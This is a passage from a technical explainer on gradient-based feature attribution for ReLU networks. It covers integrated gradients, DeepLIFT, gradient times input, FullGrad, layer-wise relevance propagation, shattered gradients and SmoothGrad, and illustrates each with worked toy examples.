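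These counts don't measure how large the error is. One neuron switching on among thousands may change the gradient very little, and the jumps from many neurons can cancel. In the alarm example, by contrast, a single kink accounts for an error as large as the output. Hanin and Rolnick's networks were small and recognized only digits, so their numbers don't apply directly to large image classifiers.

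### Integrated gradients

If the error comes from using the gradient at one end of the path, the obvious solution is to use the whole path. Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients assigns each feature

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at r + t(x − r)) dt,

which is one term of the exact formula above. The scores therefore always sum to f(x) − f(r), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. If r is a root, this is the same as conservation.

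For the alarm, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the kink at its midpoint. The gradient is (1, 1) before the kink and (0, 0) after it, so the average gradient along the line is (0.5, 0.5). Each detector gets a score of 0.5, and the scores sum to the output of 1.

In practice, a program adds up the gradients at many points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(r) and adding more points if the two don't match. The method takes far more computation than a single gradient, but averaging removes some of the gradient's noise.

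Scores can add up to the correct total and still depend on the path. If we go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising x₁ first and then x₂, the first detector gets the full score of 1 and the second gets 0, because the alarm is already sounding when x₂ starts to rise. The opposite order gives (0, 1), which also sums to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because, among methods that follow a single path, it is the only one that always gives equal scores to features that play the same role and have the same values. Sixt and Landgraf note that later work found flaws in the theoretical motivation for integrated gradients.

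Another option is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each feature's effect on the output over every order in which the features could change. It also gives (0.5, 0.5) for the alarm, but it doesn't always agree with integrated gradients. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with the origin as reference, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

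The same disagreement arises in the earlier network that computes the maximum of x₁ and x₂. The line from the origin to (3, 2) stays in one region, so integrated gradients gives (3, 0). The Shapley value gives (2, 1), because x₂ would raise the output by 2 if it were added first.

### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, avoids following a path. It runs the network once on the reference point and once on the input, and records how much each neuron changed. At each ReLU, it then replaces the slope with

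(change in the neuron's output) / (change in the neuron's weighted input).

Linear steps keep their ordinary weights. DeepLIFT multiplies these numbers back through the network in one pass, as a gradient computation does with slopes, and then multiplies each feature's result by xᵢ − rᵢ.

The alarm has one hidden neuron, with the weighted input z = 1 − x₁ − x₂. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), z falls from 1 to −1 and the neuron's output falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in z, which is −1/−2 = 0.5. The weights before and after the neuron are both −1 and each detector changes by 1, so each detector's score is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) × 1 = 0.5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores. DeepLIFT also solves the problem with max(0, x − 10). Just above the threshold, it gives x a score equal to the small output, instead of about 10.

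*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of integrated gradients. DeepLIFT averages the slope at each nonlinearity separately instead of averaging the gradient of the whole network. In the paper's experiments, the approximation was usually good, especially for simple models. But the chain rule doesn't generally hold for average slopes, so the two methods can disagree when a network has several nonlinear steps.

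Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two networks:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two networks, f and g, have the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. With the origin as reference, integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g, because f subtracts 1 after a ReLU and g subtracts it before. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists independence from such details among the common requirements for these methods. This is reasonable if the scores are meant to explain the function, since two networks with identical behaviour shouldn't need different explanations.

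DeepLIFT's scores can also fail to sum to the change in output when a network multiplies activations. Ancona and colleagues give the example max(0, x₁ − 1) · max(0, x₂). At (2, 1), the output is 1, but their version of DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT includes a separate rule for products that restores the correct sum.

Shrikumar and colleagues give a second rule for ReLUs, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately. It divides min(x₁, x₂) equally between the two features, whereas the basic rule assigns all of it to the smaller one.

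How much these corrections matter depends on the data. Shrikumar and colleagues tested a network that classified MNIST digits with 99.2 percent accuracy. They found that integrated gradients identified important pixels about as well as multiplying the gradient at the input by the pixel values, and took this to mean that cases like the alarm are uncommon on MNIST.

### The reference point remains a choice

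Both methods explain the difference between two outputs, so their scores still depend on the reference point. The table shows this for the alarm at (1, 1). It omits the gradient at the input because that gradient is always (0, 0).

| Reference point | Change in output | Gradient at the reference | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |
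| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | (0.17, 0.33) |

In every row, the last column sums to the change in output, while the one-step expansion overshoots it. But the first two reference points are both roots, and the second gives x₂ three times as much credit as x₁. Neither method provides a basis for choosing between the two answers.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that has an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. A near-zero output alone isn't enough. In their example, a tiny adversarial change to a photograph of a microscope brings its "elephant" score to zero. If we used the altered photograph as the reference to explain a photograph of an elephant, traces of the microscope could appear in the heatmap.

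Shrikumar and colleagues also use an all-zero image for digits, where black is the background. For DNA sequences they use either the average frequency of each letter or shuffled copies of the original sequence, averaging the scores over several of them. They advise choosing the reference by asking what we want to measure differences against, and they leave open how to compute a good one from the data. A black image is a less natural choice for photographs because a black cat would get no score, just like the grey stones of the building with a grey reference.

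## Why the expansion reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks

A black image seems a good reference for a ReLU network without biases, because the network outputs zero for it and an almost black copy of x lies in the same linear region as x. The expansion therefore has no remainder, and each feature's score is its value times the gradient at x. This method, gradient times input, takes one backward pass and no search for a root. But the scores depend on the network only through that single gradient, and most real networks have biases.

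### Scaling the input

A ReLU satisfies max(0, tz) = t · max(0, z) for every positive t. In a network without biases, multiplying the input by t therefore multiplies every weighted sum in the first layer by t, then every weighted sum in the second, and so on up to the output:

f(tx) = t · f(x).

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input x by a positive number t multiplies every weighted sum by a positive number t, a property called positive homogeneity. No weighted sum changes sign, so the same neurons stay active. The points tx form a ray from the origin through x. Unless x is on a boundary between linear regions, the whole ray except the origin lies in one region, where the gradient is constant.

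In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues use this ray to find a root. Take a dimmed copy of the input, εx, where ε is a small positive number. Its output is ε · f(x), and the expansion around it is

f(x) = ε · f(x) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ − εxᵢ).

As ε shrinks towards zero, the first term on the right disappears, and the relevance of feature i becomes

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ,

with the derivative taken at x. The expansion only approaches the origin because the gradient can be undefined there.

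Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give a shorter proof that needs no root. If we scale the input up by a tiny fraction ε, the output rises by ε · f(x) because the network is homogeneous. Computed from the gradient, the same rise is ε · Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, so the scores xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ sum to f(x). For example, brightening a whole photograph by 1 percent raises the output by 1 percent, and each pixel's score is proportional to its part in that rise.

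The network that computes the maximum of x₁ and x₂ has no biases. At (3, 2) its first and third hidden neurons are on, each with an output weight of 0.5, so the gradient is

0.5 · (1, −1) + 0.5 · (1, 1) = (1, 0).

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives scores of (3, 0), which sum to the output of 3. With ε = 0.01, the dimmed copy is (0.03, 0.02) and the scores are (2.97, 0). These sum to 0.03 less than the output, and that 0.03 is the output at the dimmed copy.

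Integrated gradients also reduces to gradient times input in any ReLU network without biases if the reference is black. The gradient is constant along the line from the black image to x, so its average is the gradient at x. Results by Ancona and colleagues imply that DeepLIFT gives the same result. The network's output has no kinks along this line, so correcting for them makes no difference.

### How the sum is divided

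The scores (3, 0) sum to the right total, but a small change in the input can reverse how that total is divided. If x₂ rises from 2.99 to 3.01, the scores jump from (3, 0) to (0, 3.01) while the output changes by only 0.01. Montavon and colleagues show that this jump occurs along the whole line x₁ = x₂. On either side of the line, the local gradient assigns the entire score to the larger input.

Conservation only tests what happens when we set every feature to zero at once. Ancona and colleagues define a stricter property, sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of any n features to add up to the fall in the output when we set just those features to zero. At (3, 2), setting x₂ to zero changes nothing, which matches its score of 0. But setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 1, from 3 to 2, although its score is 3. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients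 and DeepLIFT satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly. A heatmap gives each feature a single number, so it can't show that x₂ would determine the output if x₁ were zero.

Gradient times input always gives a score of zero to a feature whose value is zero, however much that feature matters to the output. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2016) trained a small network with 200 hidden neurons on handwritten digits. In a 4, the gap between the two upper strokes matters because filling it in would turn the digit into something like a 9. The gradient alone highlighted this gap, but gradient times input put nearly all the relevance on the strokes.

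Multiplying by the input also makes the heatmaps look better, perhaps better than is justified. Shrikumar and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it substantially improves saliency maps. Kindermans and colleagues found the product very crisp on clean digits, partly because the background pixels were zero. When they added random noise to the pixels, the product's quality fell, while the map of the gradient alone stayed fairly stable. They judged this by eye on a few digits. Ancona and colleagues consider it unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the original image.

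### What biases change

The bank's formula, savings + 2 · income − 4, has a bias of −4. Its gradient is (1, 2), so the applicant with savings of 4 and an income of 5 gets scores of 4 and 10. These sum to 14, but the output is 10, because the scores are relative to a person with no savings and no income, whose output is −4 rather than zero.

In a deep network, every neuron can have its own bias. Dimming the image shrinks the part of each weighted sum that comes from the pixels but leaves the bias unchanged. Neurons can therefore switch on or off as the image dims, so the ray no longer has to stay in one linear region.

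Srinivas and Fleuret show that the output of a ReLU network with biases bⱼ is exactly

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ.

The proof treats each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. If we scale x and the extra inputs by the same positive factor, every weighted sum scales by that factor too. The enlarged network is therefore positively homogeneous, so gradient times input, summed over all its inputs, equals the output exactly. The second sum contains the scores of the extra inputs.

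The table applies the formula to four functions. The third is the alarm from the previous section.

| Function | Input | Output | Sum of gradient times input | Sum of bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| savings + 2 · income − 4 | (4, 5) | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| x + 4 · max(0, x − 8) | 10 | 18 | 50 | −32 |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| max(0, x − 1) | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The bias terms can be larger than the output, as in the second row, or make up all of it, as in the third. Moving the expansion point back to the origin doesn't help, even when no bias is positive and the origin is therefore a root. Sixt and Landgraf's counterexample is a layer in which every bias is −1. Every neuron is off at the origin, so the gradient is zero and the expansion explains none of the output. The last row of the table shows this for a single neuron. In this example, any input with a positive output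 has a nonzero gradient, so it lies in a different region from the origin.

Biases also make the scores depend on where a feature's scale starts. Suppose the bank records income as the amount above 2. The formula becomes savings + 2 · (recorded income), with no bias, and the same applicant's recorded income is 3. Her scores change from (4, 10) to (4, 6), although neither her finances nor the bank's decision has changed. The new scores match those for the root (0, 2) in the first table, because shifting the scale amounts to choosing a reference point. Other shifts would also have removed the bias. Similarly, subtracting the average colour from every photograph before classifying it changes the reference from black to that colour.

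Within one linear region, a network with D features has D weights and a constant, but a saliency map has only D scores. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, because of this mismatch, no saliency map can in general have two reasonable properties at once. The first is that the map depends only on the weights and constant of the region containing x. The second, completeness, is that the output can be recovered from the map and the input. Networks without biases are an exception because their constant is always zero.

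Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict by applying integrated gradients to a function whose gradient is (1, 3) when both inputs are at most 1 and (3, 1) when both are above 1. With the origin as the reference, the scores are (10, 6) at (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking of the two features reverses even though x₁ has three times the slope of x₂ at both points. They find this counterintuitive, but it is a fault only if the scores should describe the local slopes, since integrated gradients divides the whole change in output from the reference among the features.

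### FullGrad

Srinivas and Fleuret keep the bias terms. Their full-gradient representation consists of the gradient for the input features and one term for each bias, and together with x it recovers the output exactly without requiring a reference point. For the saturated function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, where gradient times input is zero, it assigns 1 to the output bias and 0 to the hidden one. But this attributes the output to a constant in the network, and the result is the same at x = 3 or x = 100, so it is little help in understanding what the input contributed.

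The bias terms include more than the network's explicit bias parameters. Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network with averages recorded during training. Those averages are fixed after training and act as additional biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. The layer normalization in transformers is different because it uses statistics of the current input.

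The formula can also be extended to smooth activation functions by treating the difference between an activation's output and its local slope times its input as another implicit bias. The terms then add up to the network's output by definition, so the correct total isn't evidence that splitting the output this way is meaningful.

In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, each filter's bias acts at every position too. Its terms therefore form a small image of their own. FullGrad, the saliency map that Srinivas and Fleuret build from these, works as follows:

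1. Compute gradient times input for the pixels and the bias terms for every filter.
2. Take absolute values, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge it to the size of the photograph.
3. Add all the maps together.

The second step breaks conservation because taking absolute values and rescaling change the total. The map also omits the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image.

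Srinivas and Fleuret tested FullGrad on the photograph classifier VGG-16 by blacking out the pixels it scored lowest. The output changed less than with integrated gradients, the plain gradient and two other methods, which suggests that FullGrad was better at identifying unimportant pixels. In a second test, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from a dataset of small photographs and retrained a classifier on what was left. The classifier's accuracy fell furthest with FullGrad's scores.

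Neither test included gradient times input, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the bias terms. The processing in the second step also affects the results. On a task of turning a handwritten 8 into a 3, a version without absolute values or rescaling did much better, because the task requires distinguishing evidence for a digit from evidence against it. The same version did worse on the two photograph tests. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend choosing the processing to suit the application, so the full-gradient terms alone don't determine the heatmap.

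### Layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores

Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't obviously use gradients. Its basic rule, LRP-0, divides the relevance of neuron k among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions to its weighted sum:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ.

Here aⱼ is the output of neuron j in the lower layer, wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k, and zₖ is the weighted sum of neuron k's inputs plus its bias.

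At (3, 2), the maximum network's output of 3 consists of 0.5 from h₁ and 2.5 from h₃, and LRP-0 passes these amounts to the two neurons. Since h₁ = 3 − 2 = 1, x₁ receives 3/1 of h₁'s 0.5, which is 1.5, and x₂ receives −2/1 of it, which is −1. Since h₃ = 3 + 2 = 5, x₁ receives 3/5 of h₃'s 2.5, which is 1.5, and x₂ receives 2/5 of it, which is 1. The totals are again (3, 0), where the score of x₂ is zero because its two contributions cancel.

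The agreement holds in general. Suppose the relevance of every neuron in some layer equals its output times the slope of f with respect to that output, so Rₖ = aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ. This is true at the top, where the relevance is f and the slope is 1. Substituting it into the rule gives

Rⱼ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖ · (aₖ / zₖ) · ∂f/∂aₖ.

For a ReLU, aₖ/zₖ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, which equals the ReLU's slope. The sum is therefore the chain rule for ∂f/∂aⱼ, and Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. Repeating this step back to the input layer gives xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

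Shrikumar and colleagues published this equivalence in 2016. They state it for piecewise linear activations, with the biases included in the denominators and without ε, a small constant that LRP programs add to the denominators to avoid dividing by zero. "Piecewise linear" is slightly too broad, because a unit that clips its output at 1 is piecewise linear, but at z = 2 its ratio of output to weighted sum is 0.5 while its slope is 0. Their proof covers only ReLUs and max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values. Kindermans and colleagues proved the result for the same two operations, treating biases as neurons with a constant output of 1. Ancona and colleagues require that ReLUs are the only nonlinearities, that biases can receive relevance and that ε is negligible.

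When biases receive relevance, the relevance that reaches the pixels can add up to less or more than the full output. Neuron k's bias receives the share bₖ/zₖ of the neuron's relevance, which equals bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ. These are the bias terms in Srinivas and Fleuret's formula, so the totals from LRP-0 and gradient times input differ from the output by the same amount.

Propagating relevance layer by layer therefore doesn't change the scores unless we also change the propagation rule. If the gradient at x is noisy, as it often is in deep networks, the LRP-0 heatmap contains the same noise. Sixt and Landgraf extend the result to layer-by-layer Taylor expansions with locally constant root points.

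A non-negligible ε is enough to make the scores differ from gradient times input. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) shows that ε replaces the slope of an active ReLU, which is 1, with z/(z + ε), weakening the contribution of barely active neurons. With ε = 0.25 in the hidden layer of the maximum network, the factor is 0.8 for h₁ and about 0.95 for h₃. The contributions of x₂ no longer cancel, and the scores become about (2.63, 0.15), with 0.22 of the output left unassigned.

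Bassi and colleagues trained classifiers to ignore image backgrounds by penalizing any relevance assigned to them. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, the gradient times input version scored 0.55, where guessing scores 0.5, while three LRP versions scored between 0.80 and 0.91. On handwritten digits, the gap was only a few percentage points. Some of the LRP versions also used other propagation rules, so ε may not account for the whole difference. The experiment also measured how well a network could learn from the heatmaps, not whether the heatmaps were correct.

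## Why gradients of deep ReLU networks are noisy

The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with the input, but its gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. Many such jumps can make the gradient erratic while the output stays almost smooth. Suppose the output is x plus a zigzag that rises by 0.01 over a distance of 0.001, falls back over the next 0.001, and repeats. The output never differs from x by more than 0.01, but the zigzag's slope is 10 on the way up and −10 on the way down, so the output's slope alternates between 11 and −9. Near x = 5, the output is about 5, but gradient times input is about 55 or −45, depending on the third decimal of x.

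The zigzag's rises and falls cancel over a distance, but a first-order expansion uses the slope at a single point. How closely a real network resembles the zigzag depends on how similar its gradients are at different inputs.

### From brown noise to white noise

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) investigated why very deep networks are hard to train. They found that gradients at different inputs become less correlated as a network gets deeper, and named the effect shattered gradients. To isolate it, they built ReLU networks that map one number to another, with random weights and 200 neurons in each hidden layer. They then computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

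In a network with one hidden layer, the derivatives looked like brown noise, the path of a random walk. Every input weight is 1, so the neurons switch on one after another as x increases. The derivative is the sum of the active neurons' output weights, and each neuron that switches on adds one random weight to it. Neighbouring inputs share most of their active neurons, so their derivatives are similar.

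With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise. The inputs were only about 0.016 apart, yet the derivative at one gave almost no information about the derivative at the next.

### Why each layer halves the correlation

Balduzzi and colleagues explain the loss of correlation by counting paths. A path runs through one neuron in each layer on the way to the output. It contributes the product of its weights to the gradient if all its neurons are active, and nothing otherwise. Suppose there are L layers of N neurons, and the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 2/N, a common choice at the start of training.

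The products for two different paths are uncorrelated, because each path contains at least one zero-mean weight that the other lacks. The covariance between the gradients at two inputs is therefore the number of paths active for both, times (2/N)^L, the variance of a single path's product.

If an input activates half the neurons in each layer, it has (N/2)^L active paths, and the variance of its gradient is

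(N/2)^L · (2/N)^L = 1.

If a quarter of the neurons in each layer are active for both inputs, the inputs share (N/4)^L active paths, and the covariance is

(N/4)^L · (2/N)^L = 1/2^L.

Because both variances are 1, this is also the correlation. With 200 neurons per layer, each input activates 100, and the other input also activates 50 of those. So each layer halves the share of paths that the two inputs have in common. The correlation is about 0.001 (1/1,024) after 10 layers and about 0.00000006 (1/16,777,216) after 24.

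If each neuron had an independent 50% chance of being active for each input, we would expect a quarter of neurons to be co-active, meaning active for both inputs in a pair. Balduzzi and colleagues measured a co-active share of about a quarter in random networks with batch normalization, which centres every neuron's weighted input on zero across a batch of examples. Without batch normalization, the share rose with depth, and by layer 50 each neuron was active either for every input or for none. A neuron that is always active is a linear unit, so it adds no kinks. Batch normalization makes better use of the neurons but also makes the gradients noisier.

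### Skip connections

Residual networks add each layer's input to its output, so a path can bypass a layer. In a random residual network without batch normalization, the bypass contributes 1 to both the variance and the covariance of the gradient, while the layer contributes 1 to the variance and ½ to the covariance. Over L layers, the variance is 2^L and the covariance is (3/2)^L, so the correlation is (3/4)^L, which still falls exponentially but more slowly than it would without the bypass.

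Batch normalization has the opposite effect here. The signal along the skip connections grows with depth, but batch normalization keeps each layer's own contribution at the same size, so later layers change the total relatively little. The correlation becomes roughly 1/(β√L), where β scales down each layer's contribution. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. The approximation is accurate only when β²L is large and would give 1 for β = 0.1, so the 0.7 comes from the exact product in their proof, which also gives the last two rows of the table.

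| Random network | 10 layers | 24 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 0.001 | 0.00000006 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Residual, no batch normalization | 0.06 | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

In a related design, the correlation settles at about 0.61 regardless of depth, but each layer barely changes its input.

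Balduzzi and colleagues also avoided shattering without skip connections by arranging the starting weights in mirrored pairs, which makes the whole network linear until training breaks the mirroring. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such networks performed about as well as residual networks even with close to 200 layers, while an ordinary ReLU network with 198 layers did worse than a linear classifier.

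### Near copies of the same input

These theorems describe networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The theorems also assume that exactly a quarter of the neurons are active for both inputs, which may be reasonable for two unrelated photographs but not for a photograph and a slightly altered copy. The copy matters more for heatmaps, because nearly identical inputs should get similar explanations.

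A formula in *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher, 2018) lets us estimate how correlated the gradients are for two nearly identical inputs. It applies to very wide random ReLU networks without biases and depends only on the angle θ between the inputs. It implies that a neuron active for one input is also active for the other with probability 1 − θ/π, and that each layer multiplies the correlation of the gradients by this probability. The probability is ½ for inputs at right angles, as in the path-counting argument, and 0.994 for two images 1 degree apart, which differ by about 1.7 percent of the image's norm. After 24 layers, the gradients for these two images would still have a correlation of at least 0.87.

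Tsuchida and colleagues also prove that the angle shrinks from layer to layer, so later layers remove less of the correlation. Two inputs that start at right angles would keep a correlation of about 0.03 after 10 layers instead of 0.001. Deep random networks therefore don't always produce the white noise seen in the 24-layer experiment. The network in that experiment centred its neurons' inputs on zero, which may explain why even close neighbours had unrelated derivatives.

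The similar-sounding term "neural shattering" refers to something else. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses it for two-layer networks whose neurons have large weights but respond to very few training examples.

### Gradients in trained networks

Balduzzi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks with up to 50 layers on CIFAR-10. They measured how closely the gradients for batches of 256 images resembled random noise. The resemblance grew much faster with depth in networks without skip connections than in residual ones, as the theory predicts. The paper doesn't describe these networks as trained, so the experiment can't show how much shattering remains after training.

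The barbell video from Samek and colleagues gives some evidence about a trained network without skip connections, VGG-16. Its gradient fluctuated between consecutive frames, which matters for heatmaps because these frames are very similar inputs. But this is a single video, and they don't quantify the effect. They attribute the fluctuation to shattered gradients, although a plot of it isn't enough to establish the cause.

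*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) plots the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values along a straight line from a photograph to a copy with a small amount of random noise added. The two images look identical to a person, and the classifier labels every image along the line correctly. Yet the derivatives change significantly, even as a fraction of the largest derivative in the image. The gradient of a trained classifier can therefore fluctuate over changes too small for a person to see, though the plot covers only one pixel in one photograph.

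In a larger and more recent study, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared heatmaps before and after adding noise to images without changing the predicted class. It tested LeNet on small pictures of clothing (FMNIST), and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class selection of larger photographs. After ordinary training, the heatmaps deteriorated quickly as the noise increased. So even if skip connections reduce shattering, they don't make gradients stable enough to produce heatmaps that withstand this noise. The networks were of moderate size and didn't include transformers.

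### Pooling and strides

A heatmap can look noisy even if the gradient is the same for every input. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 16 × 16 image and a single convolution. The 2 × 2 filter has three weights of 1 and one of −1, and it moves two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output is 1 for three pixels in every 2 × 2 block and −1 for the fourth, which makes a regular dotted pattern.

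The pattern correctly describes this one-layer network, which subtracts every fourth pixel. The network is linear, so its gradient is the same for every image. The pattern is therefore unrelated to shattering, which is about how the gradient at a given pixel changes between inputs.

Larger networks contain similar steps. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that two common residual networks, ResNet34 and ResNet50, include filters one pixel wide that move two pixels at a time. Such a filter reads only a quarter of the positions, so it sends no gradient back to the other three quarters. Max-pooling also leaves some positions with no gradient, because it sends the whole gradient for each small window to the position with the largest value. Average-pooling divides the gradient equally among the positions in the window.

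In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a gradient map consists of rapid changes from pixel to pixel. In ResNet50, this share jumped at each max-pooling step, and it jumped similarly in an untrained copy of the network. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly changed the share. Some of the noise in heatmaps therefore comes from the network's architecture rather than from what the network has learned.

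They then removed the rapid pixel-to-pixel changes from the gradient and used what was left to predict the output for slightly altered inputs. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient, which suggests that the removed part matters little for alterations like these. But a small step along the removed part would change the output, while the filtered gradient would predict no change. Adversarial changes may well use such directions.

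### Noise that reflects the network

The noise may also accurately reflect how the network works. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that pixels scattered across the image might really be central to the decision. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) that ReLU networks sometimes do rely on individual pixels. A smoother heatmap then describes a simpler substitute for the network, a distortion they call an "explanation gap". Adversarial examples give this view some support. If adding a faint pattern to an image can change the network's label from "whale" to "turtle", a map of the network's gradients should contain faint patterns.

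Adversarial training helps test whether the architecture causes all of the noise in the heatmaps, because if it did, this training would not change them. During training, a program alters each image within a small limit to make the network's error as large as possible, and the network has to learn the right answer anyway, which makes it less sensitive to faint patterns. The table shows Bhusal and colleagues' measurements for the plain gradient, with ordinary training first and adversarial training second.

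| | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (percent) | 89.9 → 79.9 | 90.9 → 80.5 | 96.3 → 70.8 |
| Concentration on few pixels (higher is more concentrated) | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Instability relative to the output (lower is better) | 11.03 → 13.12 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 2.74 → 2.88 |
| Pixel-removal score (higher is better) | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

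The heatmaps became more concentrated and less sensitive to noise added to the images. Concentration increased very little on ImageNette, perhaps because the limit on the alterations was only 1/255 there, compared with 0.1 for the other two datasets. Part of the noise in the heatmaps evidently depends on what the network has learned.

The third row appears to contradict the improvement in stability because it measures how much a heatmap changes relative to the change in the network's output. Adversarial training makes the output steadier, so this ratio can get worse even if the heatmaps change less. Bhusal and colleagues consider the result a real weakness, because explanations can still shift when the output hardly moves. They reduced it by adding a block that blurs the network's internal signals.

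Cleaner heatmaps weren't clearly better at identifying the pixels that the networks used, as the last row shows. But in a study with 65 graduate students, the cleaner heatmaps from adversarially trained networks raised average trust in the classification from 2.02 to 3.08 out of 5, even though those networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on the study's two datasets.

Adversarial training produces a different classifier, so we can't use its cleaner heatmaps to explain what the original network was doing. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) supports this interpretation with a proof for two-layer ReLU networks. A training objective related to adversarial training selects, from the classifiers with the lowest possible error rate, those that balance small weights against a small average gradient, measured by the sum of its absolute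 entries. This favours gradients concentrated on few pixels. The proof doesn't cover the standard form of adversarial training, and such gradients can still change abruptly between inputs.

These explanations are compatible. A pooling layer can create a pattern that the network then learns to use, and a tiny change in the input can also change which pixel a max-pooling window selects. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or limitations of the saliency method.

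### SmoothGrad

If the gradient fluctuates over invisible distances, one remedy is to average it over a neighbourhood. SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the image n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + noiseₖ).

In the SmoothGrad experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range usually worked best, and using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference. For the zigzag, noise much wider than a single tooth gives an average slope close to 1, which matches the overall trend of the output.

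The averaging also changes what the scores explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that SmoothGrad's expected result is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the original network's average output over noisy copies of x. SmoothGrad therefore measures how that average would respond if a pixel changed slightly in all the noisy copies, while the plain gradient measures how the network's output would respond to the same change in the original image.

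For a network that computes the maximum of x₁ and x₂, the gradient at (3, 2) is (1, 0). If we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each input, x₁ remains larger in about 76 percent of the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad gives (0.76, 0.24). Near the line x₁ = x₂, SmoothGrad gives about (0.5, 0.5) on both sides, so the scores no longer jump when the larger input changes. However, x₂ gets a nonzero score at (3, 2) because it is larger in some of the noisy copies, even though it has no effect on the output at that point.

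Multiplying the smoothed gradient by the inputs gives scores of about 2.28 and 0.48. They sum to 2.76, while the network's output is 3 and the smoothed model's is about 3.20. In the original network, positive homogeneity guaranteed that the scores summed to the output, but the smoothed model lacks this property. SmoothGrad can therefore remove noise from a heatmap without making the Taylor expansion more complete.

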